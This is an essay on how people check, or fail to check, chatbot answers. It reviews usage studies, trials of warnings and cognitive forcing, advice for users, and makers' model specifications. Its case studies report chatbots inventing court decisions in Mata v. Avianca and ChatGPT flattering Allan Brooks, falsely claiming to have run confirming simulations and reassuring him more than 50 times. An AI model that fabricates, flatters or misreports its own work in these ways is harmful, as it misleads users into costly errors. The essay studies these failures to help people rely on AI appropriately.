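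In about 86% of the conversations, users built on earlier replies instead of accepting the first one and moving on. Those users were 5.6 times as likely to question Claude's reasoning and four times as likely to point out missing context. Anthropic advises people to stay in the conversation and push back. That may be good advice, but these figures only weakly support it. Longer conversations give users more chances to show every behaviour on the list, so the behaviours would tend to appear together even if none of them encouraged another. The sample also left out conversations without several exchanges, so it excluded anyone who asked one question and left with the answer.

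The study also found that when Claude produced a document, an app or a piece of code, users gave more detailed instructions but examined the result less. They were less likely than users in other conversations to point out missing context (by 5.2 percentage points), check facts (3.7 points) or question the reasoning (3.1 points). Perhaps a polished document looks as if it needs no checking. Anthropic offers two other explanations, that accuracy matters less for some of these products and that users test them elsewhere. Programmers, for example, usually check code by running it, which they may do without telling Claude.

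The same gap affects any study of chat logs. If the accountant Dana reads the chatbot's line about leaving with a month's notice, closes the window and gets out her contract, the log ends where it would have if she had resigned on the spot. Researchers can count the doubts that people express to a chatbot, but users who know that chatbots tend to defend or abandon their claims under pressure have good reason to take their doubts elsewhere. Chat logs may therefore show very little of the checking that the most careful users do.

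### Recording the user as well as the chatbot

Researchers can narrow the gap by recording what people do outside the chat. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, had 77 people from two universities install a browser extension that logged their clicks, scrolling, typing, copying and pauses. The participants used a chatbot based on GPT-4 to rank items by their usefulness for surviving on the moon or in a desert, summarise a scientific article, and plan a trip to Copenhagen. The researchers had told the chatbot to insert errors and defend them if challenged. For example, it might insist that matches are vital on the moon.

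The researchers scored overreliance by how many planted errors ended up in the summary and the travel plan. In the survival task, they compared each person's rankings with and without the chatbot. They cut the recordings into overlapping stretches of 10 to 60 seconds, and a program sorted similar stretches into 154 groups. The researchers kept the 54 groups whose overreliance scores held up in recordings they had set aside, and 18 of these had notably high or low scores. Finally, they read typical stretches and worked out what the people were doing.

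| Behaviour | People with high overreliance | People with low overreliance |
|---|---|---|
| Copying (trip) | Copied and pasted five or six times a minute, often whole paragraphs | Copied and pasted one to three times a minute, sometimes editing afterwards |
| Reading the task (article and trip) | Did not show the early reading pattern | Scrolled through the task text before doing anything else |
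| Consulting the chatbot (survival items) | Went back to it for each ranking | Read its reply, then ranked the items on their own |
| Moving around the page (article) | Scrolled in broad sweeps and pasted long passages at the end | Went to particular places and edited there |
| Hesitating (survival items) | Paused, questioned the chatbot and then accepted its answer | No matching pattern |

Some of these links result partly from the study's design. A person who pastes whole paragraphs from a chatbot whose answers contain planted errors will have errors in the final text, so copying is itself a form of overreliance as well as a sign of it. The people who hesitated and then gave in were arguing with a chatbot that was instructed not to concede. Participants also had only 15 minutes per task and were told to use the chatbot, which would push many people toward copying.

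The early reading pattern is more informative because it comes before the chatbot can influence the user. One participant with low overreliance reported having an idea of what to write and then fitting the chatbot's replies to it. Forming a view first gives a user something to compare an answer with. Liu and colleagues can't show that reading first caused the better results, since careful people may be more likely both to read first and to do well. The extension also recorded scrolling, which people can do without reading. Making half of the participants wait a minute before the chatbot appears would be an easy way to test whether reading first helps.

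### Court filings with invented cases

Court records show whether an answer was right and what happened to the person who believed it, which surveys and logs usually don't. In 2022 Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca, saying that a serving cart had injured his knee on a flight. Avianca asked the federal court to dismiss the case, arguing that Mata had sued too late. His lawyer Steven Schwartz used ChatGPT to look for earlier decisions that would help, and on 1 March 2023 Mata's side filed a document that cited several of them. A colleague, Peter LoDuca, signed it without checking the cases.

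At least six of the decisions did not exist. Two weeks later, Avianca's lawyers told the court that they couldn't find them. In April, the judge, Kevin Castel, ordered Mata's lawyers to produce copies, and they filed texts that ChatGPT had also written. Schwartz had asked the chatbot whether one of the cases, *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, was real, and it had replied that it was. It also said that the others were in standard legal databases.

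Schwartz had searched for *Varghese* in his firm's database, which had limited coverage of federal cases, and hadn't found it. He later testified that he thought the decision might be unpublished or hard to get, and that it never occurred to him that ChatGPT could have made it up. In June, Castel fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000. He wrote that there is nothing inherently improper about using a reliable AI tool for assistance. The lawyers had made matters worse by standing by the cases after the court questioned them.

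Such filings continued after the publicity. Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher in Paris, keeps a public database of decisions in which a court found, or implied, that someone had relied on material invented by AI. It listed about 500 cases by November 2025, when he was adding several a day. Some of the filings came from lawyers, who have a professional duty to check what they file, and others from people representing themselves.

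These numbers don't give an error rate, because courts receive millions of filings, nobody knows how many involve AI, and the database includes only fabrications that someone noticed and a judge wrote about. The legal system is also unusually good at catching this mistake, because each side has an opponent who is paid to look up its citations, while an internal business report has no such reader.

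### A mathematical discovery that wasn't one

In May 2025 Allan Brooks, a corporate recruiter who lived near Toronto, asked ChatGPT to explain pi after his young son showed him a video about it. Brooks remarked that mathematics seemed to take a two-dimensional approach to a four-dimensional world, and ChatGPT called this insightful. Over the next three weeks, in about 300 hours of conversation, the two developed a supposed theory in which numbers change over time. Kashmir Hill and Dylan Freedman of *The New York Times* reconstructed the conversation from the full transcript in *Chatbots Can Go Into a Delusional Spiral* (2025).

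ChatGPT told Brooks that the theory could break the encryption that protects payments and communications, and claimed to have run simulations that confirmed it. On its advice, he wrote to security agencies and experts, but hardly anyone answered. Brooks did question the theory. He asked ChatGPT more than 50 times whether the ideas were real or whether he was deluded, and each time it reassured him. (Richard Dawkins, by contrast, kept his doubts from Claude out of courtesy.) Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, later ran automatic classifiers on 200 of ChatGPT's messages to Brooks, and they labelled more than 85% as unwavering agreement.

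Brooks stopped believing in the theory after he described it to a different chatbot, Google's Gemini. It replied that the discovery had almost no chance of being real and that a language model can produce a convincing but false story. He took this reply back to ChatGPT, which eventually said that the work was not what it had claimed.

When Hill and Freedman had Gemini and Claude take over Brooks's original conversation partway through, both responded much as ChatGPT had. So Gemini probably ended Brooks's belief in the theory because it started afresh, without hundreds of pages that already treated the theory as a success, rather than because it was the better chatbot. The mathematician Terence Tao, who looked at the material for the newspaper, saw technical terms mixed with everyday meanings of the same words. An expert would notice that quickly, but Brooks hadn't finished high school and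 couldn't have been expected to.

Anyone who claims to have a method for breaking standard encryption can test it without mathematics by asking a friend to encrypt a short message and keep the key, then checking whether the method recovers the message. ChatGPT's simulations could not replace this test, because the chatbot both ran the supposed test and reported the result.

### A counterexample that anyone can check

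A claim that might have sounded just as unlikely turned out to be true in July 2026, when people working with Fable, an AI model from Anthropic, found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, an algebra problem from 1939. The conjecture concerns formulas that turn a list of numbers into another list of the same length, using only addition, subtraction and multiplication. For example, one formula turns (x, y) into (x + y², y), and another of the same kind undoes it by turning (u, v) into (u − v², v).

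The Jacobian determinant measures how much a formula stretches or shrinks small regions around each point. For the example above, it is 1 everywhere. Whenever the determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere, the formula can be undone near any point. The conjecture was that a single formula of the same kind must then undo it everywhere.

Refuting this requires a formula with a constant nonzero determinant that sends two different starting points to the same result. Such a formula has no inverse, because the inverse would have to return two answers for one input. The counterexample does this with three variables. It also covers every larger number of variables, since the extra ones can stay unchanged, which leaves the determinant as it was.

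In a blog post, *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), Tao noted that Fable's counterexample is extremely quick to verify but highly unlikely to be found by brute force. A student who knows some calculus can compute the determinant, substitute the two points and compare the results. Ordinary algebra software can do this in seconds. Readers can therefore check the result without trusting Fable or knowing how it found the formula.

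### What a check would have cost

| Case | A sufficient check | Who made it, and when |
|---|---|---|
| *Mata v. Avianca* | Looking up each decision in a complete legal database, which takes minutes | Avianca's lawyers, within two weeks of the filing |
| Allan Brooks | Asking a mathematician, or having the method decode a friend's message | Nobody at the time; a fresh conversation with another chatbot ended the belief after three weeks |
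| Jacobian conjecture | Computing a determinant and comparing two results, which takes seconds with software | Mathematicians, as soon as they had the formula |

The claim that was hardest to discover was also the easiest to check, so how impressive an answer sounds is a poor guide to how much work it takes to verify. Users can often make checking easier by asking for something testable, such as a citation, a worked example or a prediction, instead of an assurance that the answer is right.

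Schwartz and Brooks both asked for assurances from the chatbot that had made the claim. This felt like checking and took up the time that a real check would have taken. They had less excuse than the participants in Shaw and Nave's puzzles, who had only a few cents at stake, but checking was also harder for them. Schwartz's database was incomplete and the experts Brooks contacted didn't reply, so the quick checks in the table were less convenient than they look in hindsight.

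All three cases are famous because they ended dramatically, and each involved a claim that was either true or false. Dana can look up her notice period, but not whether she should take the job.

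## Trials of warnings, delays and other aids to judgement

Steven Schwartz and Allan Brooks could have discovered their mistakes sooner with an outside check. To make such mistakes less likely, researchers have added warnings, delays and counterarguments to AI advice, and have trained people before they use it. Many of these aids made people less likely to accept wrong advice, but several made them less likely to accept correct advice too. Counterarguments and well-timed pauses look the most promising, though the evidence comes from small groups. None of these trials tested an aid's effect more than two days after people received it.

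*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) sorts most aids into those that encourage users to weigh the evidence themselves and those that help them understand how reliable the AI is. Both kinds should widen the gap between the share of correct advice people accept and the share of wrong advice they accept. A warning that lowers both shares by the same amount leaves that gap unchanged.

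### Disclaimers, highlighted words and withheld answers

Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, compared three aids in an experiment with 400 Americans. Each participant answered two logic questions from the American law school entrance test and estimated how many chickpeas or jellybeans were in two photographed jars. They answered alone first, then saw advice from GPT-4o and answered again. The researchers chose at random whether the advice was good or bad.

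One group saw plain advice, and another saw the same advice followed by a reminder to verify it. For a third group, the researchers highlighted words to which the model had given a low probability. The fourth group got the reasoning without the final answer and had to work out the answer themselves.

The table covers cases where the advice differed from the person's first answer. For the jars, "better" advice was closer to the true number than the person's own estimate, and any move towards the advice counts as following it.

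| Version of the advice | Logic: followed right advice | Logic: followed wrong advice | Jars: followed better advice | Jars: followed worse advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 66% | 56% | 91% | 85% |
| Disclaimer | 71% | 44% | 91% | 78% |
| Highlighted words | 52% | 38% | 93% | 77% |
| Final answer withheld | 58% | 37% | 67% | 57% |

The disclaimer did best on the logic questions, where it widened the gap from 10 points to 27. It was the only aid that significantly improved the balance between following right and wrong advice (p = 0.04, meaning that a useless disclaimer would produce a result at least this strong about 4% of the time). This result is fragile because the researchers made 36 such comparisons without correcting for the number, so one or two would probably look significant by chance. Their tests also appear to be one-sided, because the p-values are about 0.5 where two groups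 behaved almost identically, and a two-sided test would give values near 1. A two-sided test would roughly double the 0.04, to about 0.08. On the jars, the disclaimer didn't significantly improve the balance.

The disclaimer was the same for right and wrong advice, so people couldn't use it to tell which advice was wrong. If it helped, it probably did so by prompting them to compare the chatbot's reasoning with their own. A warning icon did not help in Liao and Sundar's experiment, where people had not first worked out an answer.

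Highlighting low-probability words can cast doubt on true claims, because a model may give a word a low probability when it could have phrased the sentence in several ways. On the logic questions, people who saw highlighted words followed wrong advice less often. They also seemed to follow correct advice less often, but that drop could be due to chance.

If both drops are real, highlighting would do more harm than good on these questions. With highlighting, people ignored 14 more of every 100 pieces of right advice, which lost them 14 right answers. They also ignored 18 more of every 100 pieces of wrong advice, but this gained them only about seven right answers, because people's own answers were right only 36% of the time. But final accuracy in the experiment didn't differ detectably between the groups.

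Withholding the final answer from the jar advice mainly made people ignore it more often. They followed better advice 24 percentage points less often and worse advice 28 points less often. Relative to the time they had spent on the question alone, they also spent nearly twice as long on the advice as people who saw the plain version.

The aids did little to give people appropriate confidence. On the logic questions, people's confidence rose more when they wrongly followed or wrongly ignored the advice than when they made the right choice, most clearly in the highlighting group. Among those who followed the advice, only the disclaimer group gained less confidence when it was wrong than when it was right. For the jars, only the group without the final answer gained more confidence from good decisions than from bad ones. All three aids made the advice seem less helpful.

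### A disclaimer in a university course

*Disclosures & Disclaimers* (Bo, Kumar and colleagues, 2024) tested a similar reminder on 199 students in a database course at a Canadian university. The students answered a difficult assignment question alone, then revised their answers with a tutor based on GPT-4. The tutor's help was often poor. On average, students lost a tenth of the available mark after using it, while their confidence rose by almost a point on a seven-point scale.

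For half of the students, the tutor ended its replies with a reminder to check them. These students lost 0.05 of a mark, compared with 0.14 for the rest. The researchers conclude that disclaimers improved performance, but the difference was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.06). As in Liao and Sundar's experiment, the advice was mostly bad, so the trial can't show whether the reminder would also have made students ignore good help.

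The researchers also told some students what the tutor was for, using either its full hidden instructions or a short summary. Neither version improved marks. Students who read the full instructions gained less unwarranted confidence and were less likely to paste in the assignment question word for word. But both versions initially made the tutor seem more helpful, and students who had read either one were more disappointed after using the tutor, perhaps because they took a description of what it was meant to do as a promise that it would do it well.

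### Making people think first

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, introduced cognitive forcing to AI advice. Cognitive forcing means designing a system so that people have to think before they see or accept a suggestion. The researchers analysed results from 199 people who looked at pictures of meals, picked out the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a replacement. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time.

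In the ordinary versions, the AI's suggestion appeared at once with an explanation. In the forcing versions, people had to click to see the suggestion, commit to their own answer before seeing it, or wait 30 seconds for it. When the AI was wrong, people followed its choice of ingredient 48% of the time with forcing and 64% without. They found the right ingredient in 27% of these cases with forcing and 8% without, compared with 49% for people who had no AI.

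Forcing barely changed overall accuracy, which was 57% with it and 56% without. Because the AI was right on three quarters of the questions, these averages imply that when it was right, people did slightly worse with forcing (about 67%) than without (72%). Forcing helped people with wrong suggestions much more than it hurt them with right ones, but right suggestions were three times as common. With a more reliable AI, the same changes would lower overall accuracy.

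People found the forcing versions more complex. They were also slightly less keen to use them often (3.6 against 3.8 on a five-point scale). That difference could be chance, but the drop was clearer among people who said they enjoyed hard thinking. When the AI was wrong, people did worse with the systems they liked and trusted more. As with sycophancy, user ratings could therefore favour the design that leads people to catch fewer errors.

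The researchers also worry that forcing mostly benefits people who enjoy thinking. It did on the complete task, which included the replacement. But when the AI was wrong, forcing helped both groups find the right ingredient, by 21 points among those who enjoyed thinking and 17 among the others, so the inequality may be smaller than the paper's conclusion suggests.

Bo, Wan and Anderson's participants also had to answer before they saw any advice, so the results show how a disclaimer affects people who have already thought about the question. A disclaimer may work differently for someone who goes straight to the chatbot.

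### Adjusting the aid to the user's trust

An aid that appears with every answer slows down people who are already too suspicious. Srinivasan and Thomason (2026), in *Adjust for Trust*, instead used aids only when a person's trust was very low or very high. Their participants answered 30 questions with AI advice, learned the correct answer after each one and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10. Some were members of the public answering science questions, and others were doctors diagnosing invented patients. Doctors accepted 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses when their trust was high, compared with 8% when it was lower. They rejected 68% of its right diagnoses when their trust was low, compared with 40% at other times.

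When trust fell below 5, the adaptive system added an explanation supporting its answer. When trust rose above 8, it gave reasons why the answer might be wrong. In the final experiment, 60 people answered science questions with a small language model from Meta, half of them with these adaptive explanations. When trust was low, the explanations cut the share of right advice that people rejected from 65% to 44%. When trust was high, they cut the share of wrong advice that people accepted from 56% to 42%. Across both situations, people became better at telling right advice from wrong, as measured by the gap between how often they accepted each, which widened from about 17 percentage points to 32.

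This comparison covers only moments of extreme trust, which weakens it. The explanations could change people's trust, so those moments may have involved different questions or different people in the two groups. In the earlier experiments, which used a simulated AI, the benefits were usually smaller when measured across all questions. Showing the explanations every time worked less well than showing them selectively.

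Making people wait ten seconds after seeing the advice reduced overreliance when trust was high, but showing "AI is thinking" for ten seconds before the advice didn't make people more willing to accept right answers when trust was low. The AI was not doing any extra thinking during that time, and the message gave people no new reason to believe it.

Ordinary chatbots can't easily copy this method because users don't rate their trust after every reply and often never learn whether an answer was right. The researchers also tried to estimate trust from earlier questions, but their best estimates had a correlation of only 0.51 with people's own ratings. The method could also mislead people, because it shows a doubtful user only reasons to accept the answer, even when the answer is wrong. Srinivasan and Thomason warn against using such a system to manipulate users and recommend telling people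 that it tracks their trust.

### Arguments against the answer

A simpler approach is to show everyone both sides. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) gave high school graduates problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam that were too hard for most of them to solve. Each person judged eight AI answers, half of them wrong, and earned 25 cents for each correct judgement. The acceptance rates for wrong answers in the table are calculated from the study's published figures.

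| What people saw with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 53% |
| Argument for the answer | 75% | 58% |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% |
| Summary of the model's reasoning | 65% | 52% |
| The model's full reasoning | 76% | 55% |

People who saw the two-sided version and people who saw the full reasoning judged the same share of answers correctly (60.4%), though Palod and colleagues conclude that only the two-sided version improved people's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. Those who saw the full reasoning accepted more right answers and more wrong ones, so the two-sided version is better mainly where accepting a wrong answer is worse than rejecting a right one. Each version had only 25 participants, so even the improvement over seeing nothing (53.8%) could be due to chance.

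Adding analysis or changing how advice is presented doesn't always help people judge AI advice. In *From Text to Trust* (2025), adding a language model's analysis to AI predictions of people's incomes and reoffending didn't significantly change overreliance or underreliance. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), changes in how the AI presented its advice affected how often people followed it but not how well they distinguished right advice from wrong.

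Showing people a second answer has a similar limit. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) reports a test in which people saw a model's two leading answers to questions on which it had low confidence. They adopted the model's suggestion 77% of the time when it was right and 61% when it was wrong. Seeing both answers helped them recognise right suggestions, but didn't help significantly when the model was wrong. Both answers came from one model, like the characters that Ghosh and colleagues propose, so the second wasn't an independent opinion.

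Sources let users check an answer against something outside the model, and in earlier experiments links helped people reject wrong answers. Łajewska and Balog (2026) found in *Trust Me on This* that showing sources raised trust in replies to factual and technical questions, but that people largely ignored sources on subjective ones. Trust didn't always match the quality of the reply. Some people overlooked the sources when they felt they already knew the subject, so users who are confident but mistaken might not use a source-checking tool.

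### Training the user

A short lesson can make people more suspicious of a chatbot's answers without making them better at telling right answers from wrong ones. In *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, Puppart and Aru (2025) randomly assigned 36 Estonian students in their last year of school to read either a brief description of ChatGPT or a longer text that also covered how it works, its limits and its proper use. The students then solved eight maths puzzles with ChatGPT's suggestions, half of which were wrong. Those who had read the longer text accepted 49% of the wrong suggestions, compared with 56% for the others, a difference that could easily be chance. But they rejected 37% of the right suggestions, compared with 19% for the others. Their acceptance rate was therefore about 14 percentage points higher for right suggestions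 than for wrong ones, compared with 25 points for the others.

TRR 318's *Do warnings help with detecting incorrect advice from AI* reports that Tobias Peters and Ingrid Scharlau found that urging people to distrust an AI tended to lower their performance at classifying images, even though the AI's advice got worse during the experiment.

Longer, practical training has produced better results. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues, 2026) tested a two-hour workshop with pupils aged 13 to 15 at a French school. The pupils practised checking whether a question gave the chatbot enough information and whether the reply answered it. Two days later, they solved six science problems with a chatbot. The researchers suggested a question to ask for each problem, but half of these questions left out important information.

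Pupils who had attended the workshop used 52% of the incomplete questions, compared with 67% for other pupils, while both groups used the complete ones about equally often. When workshop pupils used an incomplete question, they followed it up 59% of the time, compared with 28% for the others. They also judged the replies more accurately and scored 11.4 out of 20 on the problems, compared with 10.3. The researchers had to assign whole classes according to the timetable, and 27 workshop pupils missed the test, so the groups may have differed from the start. The workshop also didn't cover checking facts against outside sources.

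In *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy*, Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene (2026) trained people to counter sycophancy. Their 60 participants ranked items by usefulness for survival, discussed the ranking with GPT-4o and then revised it. All watched a video about AI and sycophancy. About half then learned to keep their assumptions out of their questions, ask for criticism and request evidence, while the rest learned general techniques for writing clear questions. After the specialised training, the chatbot was less likely to put a user's mistaken items in the same places in its ranking. But it repeated just as many of those items overall, and the users' final rankings were no more accurate.

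Other training studies measured attitudes or intentions, which don't show how people would treat a particular answer. In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), people who acted out the training of a language model rated their own understanding of AI higher than a control group did, but trust fell by similar amounts in both groups. In *Can co-designed educational interventions help consumers think critically about asking ChatGPT health questions?*, Ayre, Taba and colleagues showed Australian adults without a university education a short animation or a set of images. Both reduced people's intention to ask ChatGPT riskier health questions but not safer ones. This is useful if people act on it, because they have to recognise a risky question but not a wrong answer.

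### How long the effects last

Most of these trials measured an aid's effect within a single session. Participants typically finished in under ten minutes in Bo, Wan and Anderson's trial and took about 15 minutes in Buçinca and colleagues'. Puppart and Aru tested students as soon as they finished reading. Even the two-day delay in the French school is short compared with the months or years over which people form habits with a chatbot.

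People who notice a disclaimer in their first ten minutes may stop noticing it after a hundred replies. Bo, Wan and Anderson call this alarm fatigue and suggest varying the warnings or showing them only where errors are especially likely. The second option works only if the system can identify which of its answers are doubtful. A two-day test can't show whether skills learned in a workshop fade over time or improve with practice.

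The trials also kept people from avoiding the aids. Participants had agreed to finish a study, usually for pay, and couldn't switch off a 30-second delay or move to a faster chatbot. Ordinary users often can, and those who find an aid most irritating may be the ones who rely on the chatbot too much.

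## Advice to users and duties on makers

Few people will use a chatbot with a built-in aid designed by researchers. Most depend on advice published by chatbot companies, courts, professional bodies, and users who have seen others go badly wrong. Much of this advice resembles what helped people in experiments, but hardly anyone has tested whether reading it helps people judge answers better, and the trials of short lessons were discouraging. Governments have also begun to impose duties on chatbot makers. China's detailed new rules cover companionship but not ordinary question answering.

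### Published advice

Anthropic's help pages tell users not to treat Claude as their only source of truth and to scrutinise any high-stakes advice it gives. OpenAI's pages warn that ChatGPT can sound confident when it is wrong, and tell users to verify important information elsewhere. This advice is sound, but it leaves users to work out which answers matter enough to check, and how to check them. Microsoft's terms for its Copilot assistant are blunter. According to Digital Watch's *Microsoft markets Copilot as a productivity boost*, they tell people not to rely on it for important advice, although the company markets it to businesses.

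Microsoft also publishes more useful guidance, but for people who build products. Its *Overreliance on AI* sets three goals: give users a realistic idea of what a system can do and how often it errs, signal when they should verify, and make verifying easy. Vorvoreanu, Passi and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering appropriate reliance on GenAI*, derived these goals from obstacles they had seen in several studies. According to the guidance, many aids can backfire. For example, people can trust an answer more merely because it has sources.

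Lawyers have a duty to check chatbot answers. American federal courts require lawyers to make a reasonable inquiry before signing a filing, and Judge Castel applied that rule in *Mata v. Avianca*. In 2024 the American Bar Association's ethics committee advised that lawyers must verify AI output, and that how much checking is needed depends on the tool and the task. The High Court in London warned in June 2025 that lawyers who cite invented cases risk severe sanctions, including contempt proceedings.

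The most specific instructions for ordinary users come from two posts on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and AI. *So You Think You've Awoken ChatGPT* (2025) addresses people who believe a chatbot has become conscious or has helped them reach a profound idea. Its companion piece, *Your LLM-assisted scientific breakthrough probably isn't real* (eggsyntax, 2025), gives steps for testing a supposed discovery.

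Most of the advice comes down to five practices. The table sets each one beside the closest experiment.

| Practice | Closest test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Answer first yourself | Buçinca and colleagues' meal questions, which combined this with two other ways of making people think | People followed wrong suggestions 48% of the time instead of 64% |
| Ask for the opposing case | Palod and colleagues' exam problems | People accepted 47% of wrong answers instead of 53%, which could be chance |
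| Ask again in a fresh conversation without stating your view | Koyuturk and colleagues' training in neutral questions | The chatbot copied users' mistakes less exactly, but users' final rankings were no more accurate |
| Open the source | Kim and colleagues' factual questions | Links cut acceptance of wrong answers from 78% to 68%, though most people never clicked one |
| Ask someone qualified | None | Plausible but untested |

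### Your own answer, then the case against the chatbot's

*So You Think You've Awoken ChatGPT* tells people to write their idea down without help, in a few sentences if possible, before showing it to anyone. They can then see afterwards which ideas were their own. This does little for people who know nothing about the question, like most of those asked about a film's costumes, except show them that they don't know.

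The evidence on opposing arguments comes from more than one small trial. In *Appropriate reliance on GenAI*, a March 2024 review of about 50 papers for Microsoft, Passi, Dhanorkar and Vorvoreanu describe a study in which people checking factual claims saw arguments for and against each one. Where a one-sided explanation would have been wrong, the two-sided version improved their accuracy by about 20%. In another study, background information from outside the model cut agreement with wrong answers from 61% to 47%. The models are old, and according to the review, people found such explanations convincing even when they contained fabrications.

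In those studies the researchers supplied the counterarguments, but users have to ask for them, and the wording matters. *So You Think You've Awoken ChatGPT* warns against relying on the words "brutally honest", which can make a chatbot criticise everything. Asking for the best case on each side should work better. Although nobody has tested this wording, Dana, the accountant with the job offer, could ask for the four strongest reasons to stay and the four strongest to go, which would make it harder for the chatbot to leave three of them out.

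Asking a chatbot "Are you sure?" is a poor way to check its answer. Passi and colleagues note that language models often apologised and abandoned correct answers when a user challenged them. In their example, a model gives the correct location of the Taj Mahal, then changes its answer to Australia. A changed answer is therefore weak evidence of which one was right.

### A fresh conversation

The first step in eggsyntax's advice is to take the idea to a leading chatbot the user hasn't discussed it with, using a new account or turning off memory and personalisation. The user attaches a document with the main claims and evidence, without saying whose work it is. Using a suggested prompt, the user asks whether the project is valid and new, whether the mathematics is right, and whether its creator is doing real research or has been fooled. Before reading the reply, the user decides how much weight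 to give it.

The post also warns that a user who gets a critical reply from a new chatbot will want to show it to the original one, which may explain the criticism away. It adds that the new chatbot may start to agree too, once a long conversation has shown what the user hopes to hear.

Good evidence supports the reasoning behind this step. In a study that Passi and colleagues describe, over 90% of a model's answers to philosophical questions matched the views users had given when introducing themselves. Allan Brooks gave up his theory after describing it to a chatbot that had not helped him develop it. But eggsyntax tested the prompt only informally, and reported in the comments on the post that Google's Gemini was still too flattering when given the prompt. No trial has compared people who follow the steps with people who don't.

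Starting a fresh conversation also removes only one source of error, the influence of the user's opinion. A model that lacks a fact will still lack it in a new conversation. The practice therefore works better for judgements about a user's own work or conduct than for facts such as dates and doses.

One reader thought people should engage with the criticisms in the reply rather than decide in advance how much it should count. eggsyntax replied that people in this position have already had plenty of feedback on details and need an overall verdict, which they will easily dismiss unless they have committed to taking it seriously. Another reader's experience supports this. They recognised their own project in the post's list of warning signs and felt crushed, but then half-convinced themselves that the post didn't apply, because the AI had only helped to organise their reasoning, and carried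 on.

### Tests, sources and experts

The next step is to publicly record a prediction that could turn out false, then run the experiment. Some readers thought this too strict, because plenty of good science starts from existing observations, as Darwin's did. The author largely agreed, but feared that mentioning any exceptions would give people who had been fooled a reason to skip the test. That is a defensible choice in a short post for people who are probably wrong, though it will put off a few who are right.

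Some of the 2025 advice is out of date. *So You Think You've Awoken ChatGPT* claims that language models stop being reliable exactly when a user tries to do something original, but Fable's counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture was both original and correct. The post also says that a chatbot's enthusiasm is unrelated to the quality of an idea. This is a little too strong, since even a flattering chatbot may praise good ideas somewhat more often than bad ones. The practical advice still holds, because such a weak sign of quality can't replace testing the idea.

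Checking a source means reading it as well as confirming that it exists. AIChE's *LLMs Enable Scientists to Publish Faster, but Quality Is a Question* (2026) cites a study of specialist legal research tools, including Lexis+ AI. Between 17% and 33% of the time, the tools gave false information or cited a real source for something it didn't support.

When users can't judge a source themselves, the obvious remedy is to ask someone qualified, but this is also the hardest to arrange. Brooks and the reader who kept going after seeing the warning post both had little success with experts. Because scientists now receive so many claimed breakthroughs, the post suggests sending the shortest possible version, with the test results and a polite request for comments. Expert help is easier to get for everyday questions. For example, a pharmacist will usually answer a question about a dose on the spot.

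### When a check is worth its cost

Nobody can do all of this for every reply. A simple rule is to check an answer if

chance of error × chance that the check catches it × loss if the error gets through > cost of checking.

Suppose 4% of answers of a certain kind are wrong, and a check that takes £8 worth of time catches 90% of the errors.

| Loss from a wrong answer | Expected saving from checking | Worth £8? | Error rate above which checking pays |
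|---|---|---|---|
| £2,000 | 0.04 × 0.9 × £2,000 = £72 | Yes | 0.44%, or 1 in 225 |
| £20 | 0.04 × 0.9 × £20 = £0.72 | No | 44%, or 4 in 9 |

The error rate has to be the rate for that kind of question. A chatbot that is wrong 4% of the time overall might be wrong about 0.1% of capital cities and 30% of local parking rules (both figures are invented). The check would then save only £1.80 on average for a capital city, even with £2,000 at stake, while a potential loss of £30 would be enough to justify it for a parking rule.

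Users seldom know this rate and are slow to learn it from experience. A chatbot that is wrong 10% of the time still has about a 12% chance of getting 20 answers in a row right, and one that is wrong 4% of the time has a 44% chance. Users would also have to check all 20 answers, because they would otherwise count unnoticed errors as correct answers. The last column of the table lets them decide without knowing the exact rate. Few people could say whether a chatbot is wrong about notice periods 2% or 6% of the time, but most would accept that the rate might be higher than 1 in 225, which is all they need to know when £2,000 is at stake.

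The rule doesn't account for the chance that a check will lead the user to give up a right answer. Suppose that asking "Are you sure?" exposed 90% of errors but also led the user to give up one right answer in 20, and that each right answer given up also cost £2,000. On average, the check would save £72 (0.04 × 0.9 × £2,000) by exposing errors but lose £96 (0.96 × 0.05 × £2,000) by overturning right answers. Looking the answer up in a dependable source, when the user can, avoids this problem.

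Someone who follows the rule will sometimes skip a check and accept a wrong answer. Passi and colleagues distinguish between judging reliance by its outcome and judging it by strategy. Accepting a wrong answer is always a mistake when judged by outcome, but it was a reasonable strategy if the AI could be expected to do better than the user on that kind of task.

In its guidance, Microsoft asks product teams for nearly the same quantities: how often mistakes occur, how hard they are to detect and what they cost. Makers can also lower the other figure in the rule, the cost of checking. If a link opened at the exact sentence that supports a claim and cut the cost of a check from £8 to 50p, checking would be worthwhile even when only £20 was at stake.

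### What makers ask of their chatbots

Anthropic uses a document it calls a constitution to train Claude. The version published in January 2026 says Claude should assert only what it believes to be true, convey as much confidence as the evidence warrants, and avoid even white lies. It also says Claude should not flatter people or foster reliance that they wouldn't endorse on reflection. Someone who asks for code may not want to learn programming, but if they have said they want to improve, Claude should help them differently. The constitution also says Claude should encourage independent thinking, partly because it talks to so many people that it could make their opinions more alike.

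OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how the company wants its models to behave, makes many of the same points. It tells models not to flatter users or always agree with them, and not to change a factual answer to suit the user's framing. It also ranks replies from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. Most of the tests that Kalai and colleagues criticise do not score answers according to this ranking.

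These documents describe the companies' aims, but Pulipaka and colleagues still found sycophancy in models from both companies. Users can't tell from a published principle whether a particular reply follows it, but outside testers can use the principle as a standard. Neither document requires a chatbot to be cold.

### Disclosure and China's rules on companions

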